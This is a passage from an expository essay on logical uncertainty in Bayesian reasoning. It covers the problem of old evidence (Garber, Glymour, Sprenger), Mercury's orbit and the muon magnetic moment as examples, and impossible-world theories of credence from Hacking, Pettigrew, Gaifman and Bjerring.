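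Ben's opponent falls between the two. She has the same blueprint and has observed nothing he hasn't, but she has traced the ball's path. Without that work, she wouldn't know which ticket to sell him. If she guessed wrong and sold him "left" for 49 cents, she would lose 51 cents.

Ben's loss shows only that he is at a disadvantage against anyone who has calculated further, just as Ann is at a disadvantage against anyone who has looked in the box. A defender of the laws can say that Ben already had everything he needed and lost money by failing to use it. That would be a fair criticism of an agent who, unlike Ben, could calculate instantly and without effort.

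Hacking suggested a weaker test, in which a person is at fault only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does, including about logic, could make a Dutch book against her. This would excuse Ben, but Skipper and Bjerring cite the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that it would excuse nearly everyone. An equally ignorant bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence that the person hasn't noticed, so she counts as rational as long as she is unaware of her mistakes. She might be more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" and still pass the test until she noticed. Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the standard definition of incoherence and propose measuring its rate.

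### Probabilities of probabilities, and ranges

Ben might try to keep the laws of probability by being uncertain about the probability itself. This makes sense for a coin. A person may think it equally likely that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, since a coin could have either bias. Ben could similarly think it equally likely that the probability of "left", given his blueprint, is 1 or 0.

But the claim that the probability is 0 is itself logically false, because the axioms and the blueprint together imply that it is 1. If Ben's second layer of probabilities obeys the laws, it must give that claim a probability of 0, which leaves him certain again. If the second layer does not obey the laws, he has moved the violation up a level without removing it. A third layer would have the same problem. And when the bookmaker asks for a price, Ben has to average his two values, which gives

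1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5.

He is back to paying up to 50 cents for a ticket that can't pay out.

Another proposal replaces each credence with a range. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, someone who is 50% to 70% sure that she turned off the gas has a set of credence functions that give different values within that range. In the standard version, each function obeys the laws of probability. If all of them give the blueprint a probability of 1, then all of them give "left" a probability of 1, so the range for "left" is the single value 1. If they range from 0.8 to 1 on the blueprint, none can give "left" less than 0.8.

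Ben could ignore this requirement and give a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for "right", buying tickets only at prices below the lower figure. He would still pay 29 cents for the ticket on the right and 99 cents for the ticket on the blueprint, and lose at least 28 cents. A range from 0 to 1 would protect him, because he would then refuse to buy the ticket on the right at any price. But if he used the same range for "left", he would also refuse to buy a $1 ticket on the left at any price. Someone who applied this policy to the 10^100th digit of π would have to give up the sensible credence of 1/10 in each value.

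## What happens to learning from evidence when a theory's consequences are unknown?

Ben's trouble with the laws of probability also arises when people learn from observation. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by their likelihoods, and a likelihood is a consequence of the hypothesis. Ann could read her likelihoods of 1 and 1/2 from the descriptions of her two machines. But a physicist with a new theory of gravity may need months or years to work out what it implies about a planet's orbit, and until then she doesn't know what likelihood to put into the rule.

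### An unknown likelihood

Suppose Dora's box holds one of two machines. One is deterministic and sends every ball the same way, and Dora has its blueprint but hasn't traced the path. The other sends each ball left or right at random with equal probability. Let h be the hypothesis that the box holds the deterministic machine, e the observation that a ball comes out on the left, and C the claim that the path on the blueprint ends at the left-hand chute. Then h implies e if C is true and rules it out if C is false. Dora has a credence of 0.5 in each of h and C, and regards C as unrelated to which machine is in the box.

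She doesn't know the likelihood of e given h, but she can average its two possible values:

P(e | h) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The random machine also gives e a probability of 0.5. So when a ball comes out on the left, her credence in h stays at 0.5. But the observation does change how she divides her credence among the four possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence before the ball | Probability of e | Credence after e |
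|---|---|---|---|
| h is true and C is true | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h is true and C is false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| h is false and C is true | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h is false and C is false | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Her credence in C is now 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The ball's fall ruled out one of the two ways C could be false, so she is more confident about the result of a calculation she hasn't done.

Dora then traces the blueprint. If C turns out to be true, her credence in h rises to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. If C turns out to be false, it drops to 0. Before she does the calculation, these results average

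0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5,

so she can't expect the calculation to move her credence in h in either direction. If she had left her credence in C at 0.5 after seeing the ball, the average would have been 1/3, and she would have expected to lose confidence in h just by doing the calculation.

Dora would have ended up with the same credences if she had traced the blueprint first. She would have learned nothing from the tracing about which machine was in the box, and seeing the ball would then have changed her credence in h from 0.5 to either 2/3 or 0. Because she saw the ball first, her credence in h changed when she did the calculation instead.

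A logically omniscient agent has always done the calculation before it learns from evidence, and Dora's credence of 0.5 in C is as incoherent as Ben's credence in "left". But once she treats both values of C as possible, she can use ordinary probability arithmetic to learn from the ball and from the blueprint.

### Mercury's orbit

The best-known scientific example is the orbit of Mercury. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves around by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, which leaves an anomaly of about 43. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century when Einstein showed in November 1915 that general relativity yields it. In modern notation, the theory adds an angle of

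6πGM / (c²a(1 − ε²))

to each orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and ε its eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle). For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits per century make 43.

Einstein could not have been sure of this result in advance. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had done the calculation for an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds.

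Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, used this episode to argue that Bayesians can't explain a common kind of scientific argument. By 1915, physicists were already certain of the anomaly e, so P(e) was 1. If someone is certain of e, she is also certain of it on the supposition that a new theory T is true, so P(e | T) is 1 as well. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T).

Conditioning on e therefore changes nothing, although physicists found Einstein's argument "enormously forceful". Glymour also mentions Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established. The problem mostly remains even if nobody is completely certain of the evidence. If T entails e and P(e) is 0.99, conditioning on e raises a credence of 0.4 in T only to about 0.404.

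One reply is to use the credence that scientists would have had in e if they hadn't already known it. This is easy for a coin, because everyone had a credence in heads before the toss. But Glymour points out that confidence in the Mercury anomaly grew by stages. Urbain Le Verrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut short an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle got nearly the same value as Newcomb by a different method. The old evidence therefore came partly from calculation too, since observation alone can't show how much of Mercury's motion Newton's theory explains.

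The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1988) adds in *The problem of old evidence* that the anomaly could have stayed unknown until 1915 only if the previous century of science had gone very differently. He sees no good reason to be confident that scientists with that history would have taken Einstein's theory seriously or seen what it implied about the planets.

### Learning that h entails e

Daniel Garber, the philosopher who named the problem of old evidence, replied to Glymour in 1983. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* separates two questions. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for general relativity now that it no longer raises anyone's confidence in the theory. Garber assumes that some version of the reply about what scientists would have believed can answer this. The second is how Einstein's confidence could rise in 1915 when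 he already knew about the anomaly. Garber answers that Einstein learned that his theory h entails the evidence e.

A logically omniscient agent could never learn this, because her initial credence in any new theory would already take e into account. Garber thinks much the same is true of someone who builds a theory to fit e and knows from the start that it fits. In both cases, he accepts Glymour's conclusion that e does not raise the agent's credence in the theory.

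To model anyone else, Garber needs to assign credences between 0 and 1 to statements of the form "h entails e", written h ⊢ e. He considers an idea from the statistician I. J. Good: an agent who discovers that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1, then adjusts her other credences to make them coherent. But if e is old evidence, P(e | h) is already 1, so the discovery would not change her credences.

Garber instead changes what counts as a possible state of the world. He compares Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to her problem. She enters h ⊢ e as an *atomic* statement, so the calculator ignores its internal structure. Any assignment of "true" and "false" to the atomic statements then counts as a possible state, including some that logic rules out. By this standard, a credence of 0.4 in h ⊢ e is coherent, because bets based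 on it don't lose in every state.

An atomic statement could mean anything, so Garber adds a constraint. For all statements A and B that the user enters,

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

In other words, the agent gives no credence to the possibility that A is true and A entails B, but B is false. This is a version of *modus ponens*, the rule that lets a person infer B from A and "if A, then B". Garber proves that agents can obey the constraint and still be uncertain about almost every entailment. He also proves that learning h ⊢ e can raise the probability of h even if e is already certain. In his example, e has a probability of 1 and the rest of the credences are as follows:

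| | h is true | h is false |
|---|---|---|
| h ⊢ e is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h ⊢ e is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent's credence in h starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If she discovers that h entails e, only the first row remains, and her credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

With other starting credences, the same discovery could lower her credence in h or leave it unchanged. Garber notes that it rises exactly when

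P(h ⊢ e | h) > P(h ⊢ e | not-h).

In the example, the two sides of the inequality are 0.75 and about 0.17. He could not find an illuminating general account of when it is reasonable to expect the inequality to hold.

Dora's box is a clear case. The deterministic machine must send the ball one way or the other, so h entails either "left" or "right". Once she has seen the ball come out on the left, h can be true only if it entails "left". The left side of the inequality is therefore 1, while the right side is still 1/2. Similarly, if an agent is certain of e and certain that a theory entails either e or its negation, but isn't sure which, then learning that it entails e must raise her credence in the theory. General relativity had to give some figure for Mercury, so Einstein's discovery seems to fit this pattern.

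Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, developed Garber's proposal by seeking conditions that guarantee a rise in confidence. One condition is that the agent would not lose confidence in the theory on learning only that it entails something about the evidence, right or wrong. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, describes a scientist who doesn't meet this condition. She has a credence of 0.6 in her theory and thinks that it might entail nothing about the evidence. If it does entail something, she considers it equally likely to be right or wrong. Learning only that it entails something would therefore lower her credence in the theory to 0.5 at most. But learning that it entails the correct answer could still raise her credence well above 0.6, so Jeffrey's argument doesn't cover some striking confirmations.

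### What does the new statement mean?

Eells also thinks Garber's theory requires both too much and too little. An agent must be certain of every tautology she can build from the atomic statements with "and", "or" and "not", however long it is. Yet she may doubt "everything that is red is red", because its truth depends on the word "everything" and the theory therefore treats it as atomic. Garber's line between required and optional knowledge depends on the type of logic, whereas Eells thinks it should depend on how complex the logical fact is. He does not offer a measure of complexity.

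Van Fraassen's main objection is that the constraint doesn't make h ⊢ e mean "h entails e". "A and B" would satisfy it just as well, since "A and B" can't be true if B is false. A stubborn Bayesian could therefore insist that Einstein must have learned *something* in 1915, label it "h ⊢ e", and prove the same theorems without explaining anything. The objection is fair about what the constraint achieves, but the calculator doesn't determine what h and e mean either. Garber expects the user to supply the meanings of h, e and h ⊢ e.

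Van Fraassen then considers strengthening the constraint with a version of *conditional proof*, the rule that anyone who can derive B by supposing A may conclude that A entails B. In his version, if B is certain given A in every set of credences the agent could reach by updating, then she must be certain of A ⊢ B. But updating never lowers a credence of 1. Once she is certain of e, e stays certain given h in every set of credences she can reach, so she must already be certain that h entails e. Einstein, who already knew e, could then not have discovered that h entails it. The only way van Fraassen sees to avoid this is to include credences the agent might have had without knowing e, which brings back the earlier difficulties.

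This version of the rule may be too strong, because someone can be certain of B without deriving it from A. Someone who is certain that Mercury has no moons remains certain when she supposes that astrology is true, but she wouldn't conclude that astrology entails it.

John Earman objects in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that Garber explains how a discovery about logic supported general relativity, when the question was whether the astronomical data did. For example, a student may first hear about the theory and its prediction for Mercury in the same lecture. She never has a credence in the theory before learning that it yields the anomaly, so learning this can't raise her credence, but Mercury's orbit still gives her evidence for the theory.

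Eells answers part of this by counting e as evidence for a theory if learning e raised the person's credence in the theory at some time in the past. But the order in which she learned things can then matter. Suppose her credence in the theory starts at 0.5. If she learns e first, her credence rises to 0.7, then to 0.8 when she learns another fact f, so e counts as evidence for the theory. If she learns f first, her credence rises to 0.9, then falls to 0.8 when she learns e, so e counts as evidence against it.

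Glymour had already considered Garber's idea in 1980 and thought it correct "in a sense". He agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but doubted that the connection is just entailment. He thought the important task was to find out what kind of connection makes one thing evidence for another, and that degrees of belief contribute little to that task.

### Later proposals

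In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "h entails e" with "h adequately explains e", which also covers theories that make the evidence only probable. They compared four cases: only h explains e, only its rival does, both do, or neither does. They assumed, roughly, that h is at least as credible in either case where it explains e as in either case where it doesn't, and more credible in most of these comparisons. Learning that h explains e then raises the credence in h. The assumptions are plausible in Einstein's case, but they are close to the conclusion itself.

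Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, combined Garber's idea with the philosopher Colin Howson's suggestion of removing the old evidence from a scientist's beliefs, so that the likelihoods no longer all equal 1. Sprenger's assumptions resemble those in Dora's example. If h is true and explains e, e is certain or nearly so. If h is true but doesn't explain e, e is less likely. If h is false, whether it explains e makes no difference to how likely e is. When the scientist restores e to her beliefs, learning that h explains e raises her credence in h, as it raised Dora's from 0.5 to 2/3.

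Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that scientists like Einstein already know e when they make the discovery, and that their confidence rises while they know it, so an explanation should use the credences they actually have. Dora's actual credence in h rises while she knows e, so the objection doesn't apply to her. But she had credences in h and C before she saw the ball, whereas Einstein never had a credence in general relativity without knowing about Mercury, so neither Garber nor Sprenger can get his starting credences from his history.

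Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's own solution for the sake of argument but finds the two 2015 proposals "either unsound or under-motivated". Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and says classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward answer. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) likewise argues that there was never a real problem and that Glymour misunderstood how Bayesian analysis works. It holds that Mercury's orbit had considerable value as evidence for general relativity, although scientists who fit a theory to old evidence may overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence. *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025) returns to Howson's defense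 of asking how much old evidence would have supported a theory if nobody had known it.

These classical answers can explain how strongly e supports h once someone knows the likelihoods, but not what a scientist should believe before she has worked them out, or why finishing the calculation should change her mind.

Other philosophers look for the new information elsewhere. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence. For instance, Le Verrier suggested that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury, and ruling this out gave people more reason to believe Einstein's theory. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* instead uses the idea that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments. On such a view, a scientist might consider a theory in a fragment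 that doesn't contain e, so e could still raise her credence in the theory there.

*Logical Induction* (2016), which introduced the market-like method of assigning credences, claims to solve the problem only in a "weak sense". The method gradually gets better at finding patterns in data it already has. A strong solution would also explain how to devise new theories such as general relativity, and the method does so only by brute force, trying every sufficiently fast way of detecting patterns.

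### The muon's magnetic moment

A recent dispute in particle physics shows how much a likelihood can change without any change in the theory. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, acts as a tiny magnet. The simplest quantum theory predicts a magnetic strength, g, of exactly 2, but short-lived particles around the muon make g slightly larger. Physicists call half the excess, (g − 2)/2, the *anomalous magnetic moment*. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles and all forces except gravity, implies a definite value for this moment once measurements have fixed the theory's constants.

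Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, reviewed the calculations and gave a consensus prediction. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, updated it. *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) cites both reviews, along with a June 2025 measurement that is accurate to 127 parts per billion. The table gives all three values in units of 10^−11:

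| | Anomalous magnetic moment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by Aoyama and colleagues | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction by Aliberti and colleagues | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurement of June 2025 | 116,592,071 | 15 |

The prediction rose by 223 units, more than five times the uncertainty stated in 2020. The 2020 prediction is 261 units below the measurement, or 5.7 times their combined uncertainty, which would be strong evidence of particles or forces missing from the Standard Model. The later prediction is 38 units below, or 0.6 times the combined uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measured value is about eight million times more likely under the later prediction than under the earlier one. Bell curves often describe large errors badly, so that factor is unreliable, but it shows how much our judgment of a theory can depend on a calculation.

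Seeing the ball changed Dora's credence in C, which suggests that a measurement that disagrees with a prediction should likewise make physicists less confident in the prediction. Someone who took the 2020 figure and its uncertainty for granted would have to treat the mismatch as evidence against the Standard Model.

The muon is a mixed case, however, because the predictions rely partly on measured data. The most uncertain large contribution comes from particles made of quarks. In 2020 the reviewers derived it from experiments that measured how often colliding electrons and positrons produce such particles. A 2023 experiment in Novosibirsk gave results that conflicted with the earlier ones, and in 2025 the reviewers used supercomputer calculations based on the equations of the strong force, which binds quarks together. Those calculations also use a few measured quantities, such as the masses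 of certain particles. The prediction therefore changed partly because measurements conflicted and partly because physicists had become better at calculating what their theory implies.

Calling the second part logical uncertainty is an interpretation, since physicists usually include all of it in the "theory uncertainty". The label fits to the extent that the equations and the measured constants already determined the answer in 2020, but physicists could not calculate it precisely enough.

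## Can logically impossible situations be counted among the possibilities?

When Dora learned from the ball, she was still giving credence to two possibilities that her blueprint made logically impossible. Some philosophers want the theory to allow such possibilities. They then have to explain which ones a person may count, and what limits her credences once she counts them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of an impossible world, including a way that things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail. Such worlds matter for logical uncertainty because a person may be unable to tell them from possible ones.

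### What a person has not ruled out

Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* distinguishes what a person knows from what follows from it. Someone can know p, know that p implies q and know how to infer q from them, yet not know q because she hasn't made the inference. Hacking therefore calls a situation *personally possible* for someone if she has not yet ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. On this view, accepting a set of bets shows that she is irrational only if she would lose money in every situation that is personally possible for her.

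Reasoning then rules out possibilities, just as observation does. Ann shortens her list by opening the box, and Ben shortens his by tracing the blueprint. The ordinary laws of probability also gradually apply again as a person discovers how her statements are related. Once she learns that a statement is a logical truth, her credence in it must be 1. Once she learns that two statements are incompatible, her credence in "one or the other" must be the sum of her credences in each.

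Pettigrew develops this into a fuller theory. For each person at each time, the theory uses a set W of personally possible worlds and a set F of things she has credences in, which we can treat as sentences. Every sentence in F must be true or false in every world in W, but the worlds don't have to obey logic. In one of them, all the axioms of arithmetic might be true even though there are only finitely many primes.

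Hacking came to define personal possibility by what a person knows. Pettigrew defines it by what the person's observing, reasoning and other mental activity have ruled out, so his theory doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge. His theory also covers some impossibilities that reasoning alone would never reveal. For example, Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so Carmichael can't have been a protégé of the civil rights organizer Ella Baker unless Ture was too. But someone who has never heard that Carmichael changed his name can reasonably leave open the possibility that Carmichael was her protégé and Ture was not.

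Pettigrew argues that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments should consider the personally possible worlds, meaning those an agent has not ruled out, because rationality means doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective. If an alternative is better in every world she has not ruled out, it is better from her perspective.

Applied to W, both arguments support a weaker norm, which Pettigrew calls *Personal Probabilism*: a person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds she has left open. In symbols, let v_w(X) be 1 if sentence X is true in world w, and 0 if it is false. A person's credences c satisfy the norm if there are weights λ_w, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that for every sentence X in F,

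c(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X).

In Pettigrew's example, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but she hasn't noticed this yet. All eight ways of making the three sentences true or false are therefore possible worlds for her, and any credences between 0 and 1 satisfy the norm. She may even be more confident of A than of C. When she notices that C means "A or B", she rules out four of the eight worlds. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal the sum.

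Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, finds a difficulty with adding impossible worlds to models of credence. Under weak assumptions, most of the propositions built from the enlarged set of worlds are, in an important sense, inexpressible. In Pettigrew's example, eight worlds form 256 sets, and the sentences A, B and C correspond to only three of them. But Pettigrew doesn't require F to contain a sentence for every set, so the person needs no credence in the other 253.

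### A student and Peirce's law

Peirce's law is the formula

((p implies q) implies p) implies p.

Here "p implies q" is false only if p is true and q is false. Pettigrew imagines a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to find out whether the law is a tautology. She understands the formula, but he thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to be unsure of it when she starts, and to grow more confident with each row she completes. Her finished table looks like this:

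| p | q | p implies q | (p implies q) implies p | Peirce's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | T |
| F | T | T | F | T |
| F | F | T | F | T |

Let p be "it will rain tomorrow" and q be "the bus will be late". Before she fills in anything, for all she knows, the last column could be any of 16 sequences of T and F. Each can be paired with any of the four combinations of rain and lateness, so she has 64 personally possible worlds. Only four of them are logically possible, because only one of the 16 columns is correct.

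Suppose she gives a credence of 0.4 to the column with four Ts and 0.04 to each of the other 15. She also considers the four combinations of rain and lateness equally likely, whichever column is correct. When she finds a T in the first row, eight columns remain. Their total weight was 0.4 + 7 × 0.04 = 0.68, so her credence that the law is a tautology rises to 0.4/0.68, or about 0.59. The rest of her work goes as follows:

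| Rows completed | Worlds left | Credence that the law is a tautology | Credence that it is true of tomorrow's rain and bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column starts higher because the law could be true of tomorrow even if it failed in some other row. The standard laws of probability would require a credence of 1 in both columns from the start, but every line of the table is rational by Pettigrew's norm. The four worlds left at the end differ only in the facts about the rain and the bus, so her remaining uncertainty is entirely empirical.

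### Learning something one had no sentence for

The student can update by conditionalization because she already has a credence in "the first row is T". But the person who notices that C means "A or B" had no sentence in F that said so. Pettigrew argues that a theory needs both kinds of learning, and covers the second with a rule he calls *superconditionalization*. The person finds weights on her worlds that reproduce her present credences, removes the worlds she has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. If E is the set of worlds that remain, her new credences are

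c′(X) = Σ_{w in E} λ_w v_w(X) / Σ_{w in E} λ_w.

Suppose she already knows that C is "A or B" and is about to find out whether A and B are both true. Her credences in A, B and C are 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. Only one set of weights gives these numbers: 2/12 for both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she learns that A and B are not both true, the remaining weights add up to 10/12. Dividing by that total gives her new credences of 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Her credence in C is now the sum of the other two, as it should be when A and B are not both true.

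Pettigrew proves that a person who plans to respond in a way that breaks this rule is open to a Dutch book, with some bets made before she learns and some after. Some other combination of credences and plan would also be more accurate in every world she has left open.

However, the rule may leave her a wide choice of weights. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in each of A, B and C before she notices what C means. She could get these credences by giving a weight of 1/2 to "all true" and 1/2 to "all false", or by giving 1/8 to each of the eight worlds. When she notices that C is "A or B", her credence in C stays at 1/2 with the first set of weights and rises to 3/4 with the second. Her original credences don't determine which set she should use.

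### Gaifman's limited stock of sentences

Gaifman's 2004 paper limits the sentences an agent considers instead of adding impossible worlds. At any time, the agent has credences in a limited set of sentences, and these credences must respect only the logical relations she can derive using sentences in that set. Gaifman calls this structure a *local algebra*. The laws of probability apply inside it, but they don't require her to respect relations she could derive only by using other sentences.

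The paper also sketches a way to assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to statements of pure arithmetic, where the usual laws would allow only 0 or 1. Suppose an agent is looking at a 100-digit number N, and her small stock contains "N is prime", "N is divisible by 3" and the fact that these are incompatible for a number of that size. She can coherently have a credence of 1/230 in the first, based on how common primes are, and 1/3 in the second.

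Now suppose she sums the digits of N, gets 450, and adds the rule about digit sums to her stock. Her credence that N is divisible by 3 must rise to 1, and her credence that it is prime must fall to 0. She could already see the digits, but nothing in her earlier stock connected them with divisibility. Gaifman emphasizes that credences of this kind shift with context.

Garber's proposal fits one of two existing replies to Savage that Seidenfeld and colleagues list, relaxing the *closure conditions* on the algebra. These conditions normally require anyone who has credences in some statements to have credences in every statement she can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". Garber kept that requirement but treated "h entails e" as an atomic statement.

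One objection is that people's doubts don't follow the boundaries of any restricted logic. Someone may remember that the seventh decimal of π is 6 but forget that the sixth is 2. The usual proof of the seventh decimal shows that π lies between 3.1415926 and 3.1415927, which also proves the sixth. A logic strong enough for this proof would give both decimals, and a weaker one would give neither.

Gaifman's best reply is that a remembered fact can enter the stock without its proof, so the stock could contain "the seventh decimal is 6" but not the two bounds on π. This gets her credences right, but her memory explains them, and the restricted logic only represents the result. Pettigrew's theory has less trouble here because it doesn't assume that a person does all her reasoning in one limited language. On his account, she has ruled out the worlds where the seventh decimal is not 6 but not those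 where the sixth is not 2.

### What would a bet pay in an impossible world?

Suppose the student buys a ticket for 39 cents that pays $1 if Peirce's law is a tautology. In some of her 64 worlds, the third row comes out F. If the meanings of "implies" and "T" settle the bet, the ticket must pay $1 in every world. But if nobody may consult those meanings, it is unclear what would settle the bet.

The best reply is that people settle bets in the actual world. The student and the bookmaker can agree that their teacher will complete the table and pay out according to the last column. Both understand this procedure, though neither has carried it out. The student's impossible worlds represent the results she can't yet rule out, and Pettigrew requires only that each one assign "true" or "false" to each of her sentences.

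This reply works for truth tables and digits of π, because some procedure is sure to give an answer. It doesn't work for a statement that has neither a proof nor a refutation, which is why MacFie excludes such statements. The accuracy argument applies more widely, because it needs a truth value in each world but no method of finding out which one is correct.

### Does anything still constrain belief?

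If a person can count any impossible world as a possibility, she may seem free to believe anything. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worried in 2018 that a norm like Pettigrew's would be empty. Such a norm requires a person to be certain of whatever is true in all her personally possible worlds, but any statement might be false in a world that is personally possible for somebody.

Pettigrew replies that even if there is no statement *everyone* must be certain of, it doesn't follow that there is none a particular person must be certain of. In teaching logic, he has often proved that "p implies q" implies "not-q implies not-p". He has therefore ruled out every world where that formula is false, and he would be irrational if some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it. The same is true of the student once she finishes her table. If her credence in Peirce's law were still 0.9, she would sell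 a $1 ticket on it for 91 cents and lose 9 cents in every world she hadn't ruled out.

The norm requires very little of someone who has never thought about how her sentences are related. Pettigrew deals with laziness separately, by asking whether the expected benefit of more reasoning would justify the resources it uses.

Another objection is that the original problem returns in a new form. A person may fail to notice that a complicated sentence is a tautology, so perhaps she can also fail to notice that it is true in all her personally possible worlds. Pettigrew answers that she can't. A world stops being personally possible for her only when her own thinking rules it out, and he holds that she can't rule out every world where a sentence is false without realizing that she has done so.

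The answer is convincing when a single piece of reasoning, such as a truth table, rules out every world where the sentence is false. It is less convincing when the reasoner rules out some of those worlds on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, for different reasons. The sentence may then be true in every world that remains, though she has never considered the two results together. Pettigrew could say that she has not really ruled those worlds out until she combines the results. But then what she has ruled out depends on which results she has combined, and his theory doesn't explain how people combine them.

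### Excluding only the obvious contradictions

A natural compromise is to exclude worlds with obvious contradictions and keep those whose contradictions are hard to find. In a letter to the logician Graham Priest, David Lewis wrote that he reasoned about "subtly impossible situations" but didn't understand how to distinguish them from blatant ones. Bjerring (2013) proves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that one attractive way of drawing the line fails.

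Bjerring considers an agent who never misses a conclusion she can reach in one step from what she knows. For example, if she knows A and "A implies B", she also knows B. He calls a set of statements *blatantly inconsistent* if it leads to a contradiction in at most one step, and *subtly inconsistent* if it takes more steps. The statements A, "A implies B" and "not-B" are blatantly inconsistent. The statements A, B, "A implies (B implies C)" and "not-C" are subtly inconsistent, because it takes two steps to reach C.

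Eells wanted the line between required and optional logical knowledge to depend on complexity, but the length of a statement would be no better a way to draw it. "A and not-A" is an obvious contradiction however long A is. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is short, but neither the conjecture nor its denial is an obvious contradiction.

Bjerring's theorem says that no set of worlds can meet all three of these conditions:

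1. It contains some impossible worlds.
2. Every world in it settles every statement, by containing either the statement or its negation.
3. No world in it contains a blatant inconsistency.

Peirce's law, "((p implies q) implies p) implies p", illustrates why. Suppose the law is false in some world. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so "(p implies q) implies p" must be true there and p must be false, or one step would already give a contradiction. The world must also make "p implies q" either true or false. If it is true, p follows in one step from "(p implies q) implies p". If it is false, its first part, p, must be true. Either way, p is both true and false, and a single step is enough to show it.

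The general proof starts with the atomic statements, those that don't contain "not" or "implies", in a world without any blatant inconsistency. These have definite truth values, and each longer statement must have the value that the truth tables give it, because any other value would create a blatant inconsistency. The world is therefore logically possible. If a world instead makes the premises of a thousand-step proof true and its conclusion false, and gives every line a truth value, then it must contain a blatant inconsistency at some particular step.

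Bjerring proves this for the logic of "not" and "implies", from which we can define "and" and "or", and expects similar results for stronger logics. The logic he covers is enough to create the problem in the world whose number starts at 27. An agent who knew that world's description and excluded every blatantly impossible world would immediately know that the number peaks at 9,232. Letting her take two or three steps instead of one would only make her exclude more worlds.

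The student avoids this result because her 64 worlds don't settle "p implies q" as a separate statement. If she added "p implies q" and "(p implies q) implies p" to F and excluded every one-step error, she would be certain of Peirce's law without drawing up the table.

Pettigrew can respond by rejecting the third condition. His theory removes a world only when a person has actually ruled it out, so worlds with blatant contradictions can remain until she notices them. Each one-step check may take her almost no effort, but there are far too many to make. He also sees an advantage in not needing a boundary between subtle and blatant contradictions. However, we can't tell from his set of worlds which conclusions a competent person would find easy.

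Bjerring considers it more promising to reject the second condition and allow *partial* worlds, which leave some statements unsettled. Gaifman's limited stock of sentences has a similar effect, since it leaves out many of the intermediate steps in a proof. But a partial world can leave out too much. For example, "A and B" can be true in a world that leaves A unsettled, though any competent person would infer A at once. Bjerring leaves open how much a partial world must settle.

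A different response is to model what people can work out separately from what they already believe. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper argue that existing models with impossible worlds can't describe agents who are competent at logic but not logically omniscient. Their model represents the inferences an agent can make from her beliefs, so she can lack a belief that she could easily infer. Mai (2024) develops a similar logic and compares it with theirs.

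The same two philosophers complain that Hacking shows why logical ignorance can be rational but doesn't capture what people with limited minds can and cannot infer. Pettigrew grants that he has no account of how people actually reason, and suggests using the two philosophers' account. It would explain how a person comes to rule out a world, and his rule would explain how her credences should then change.

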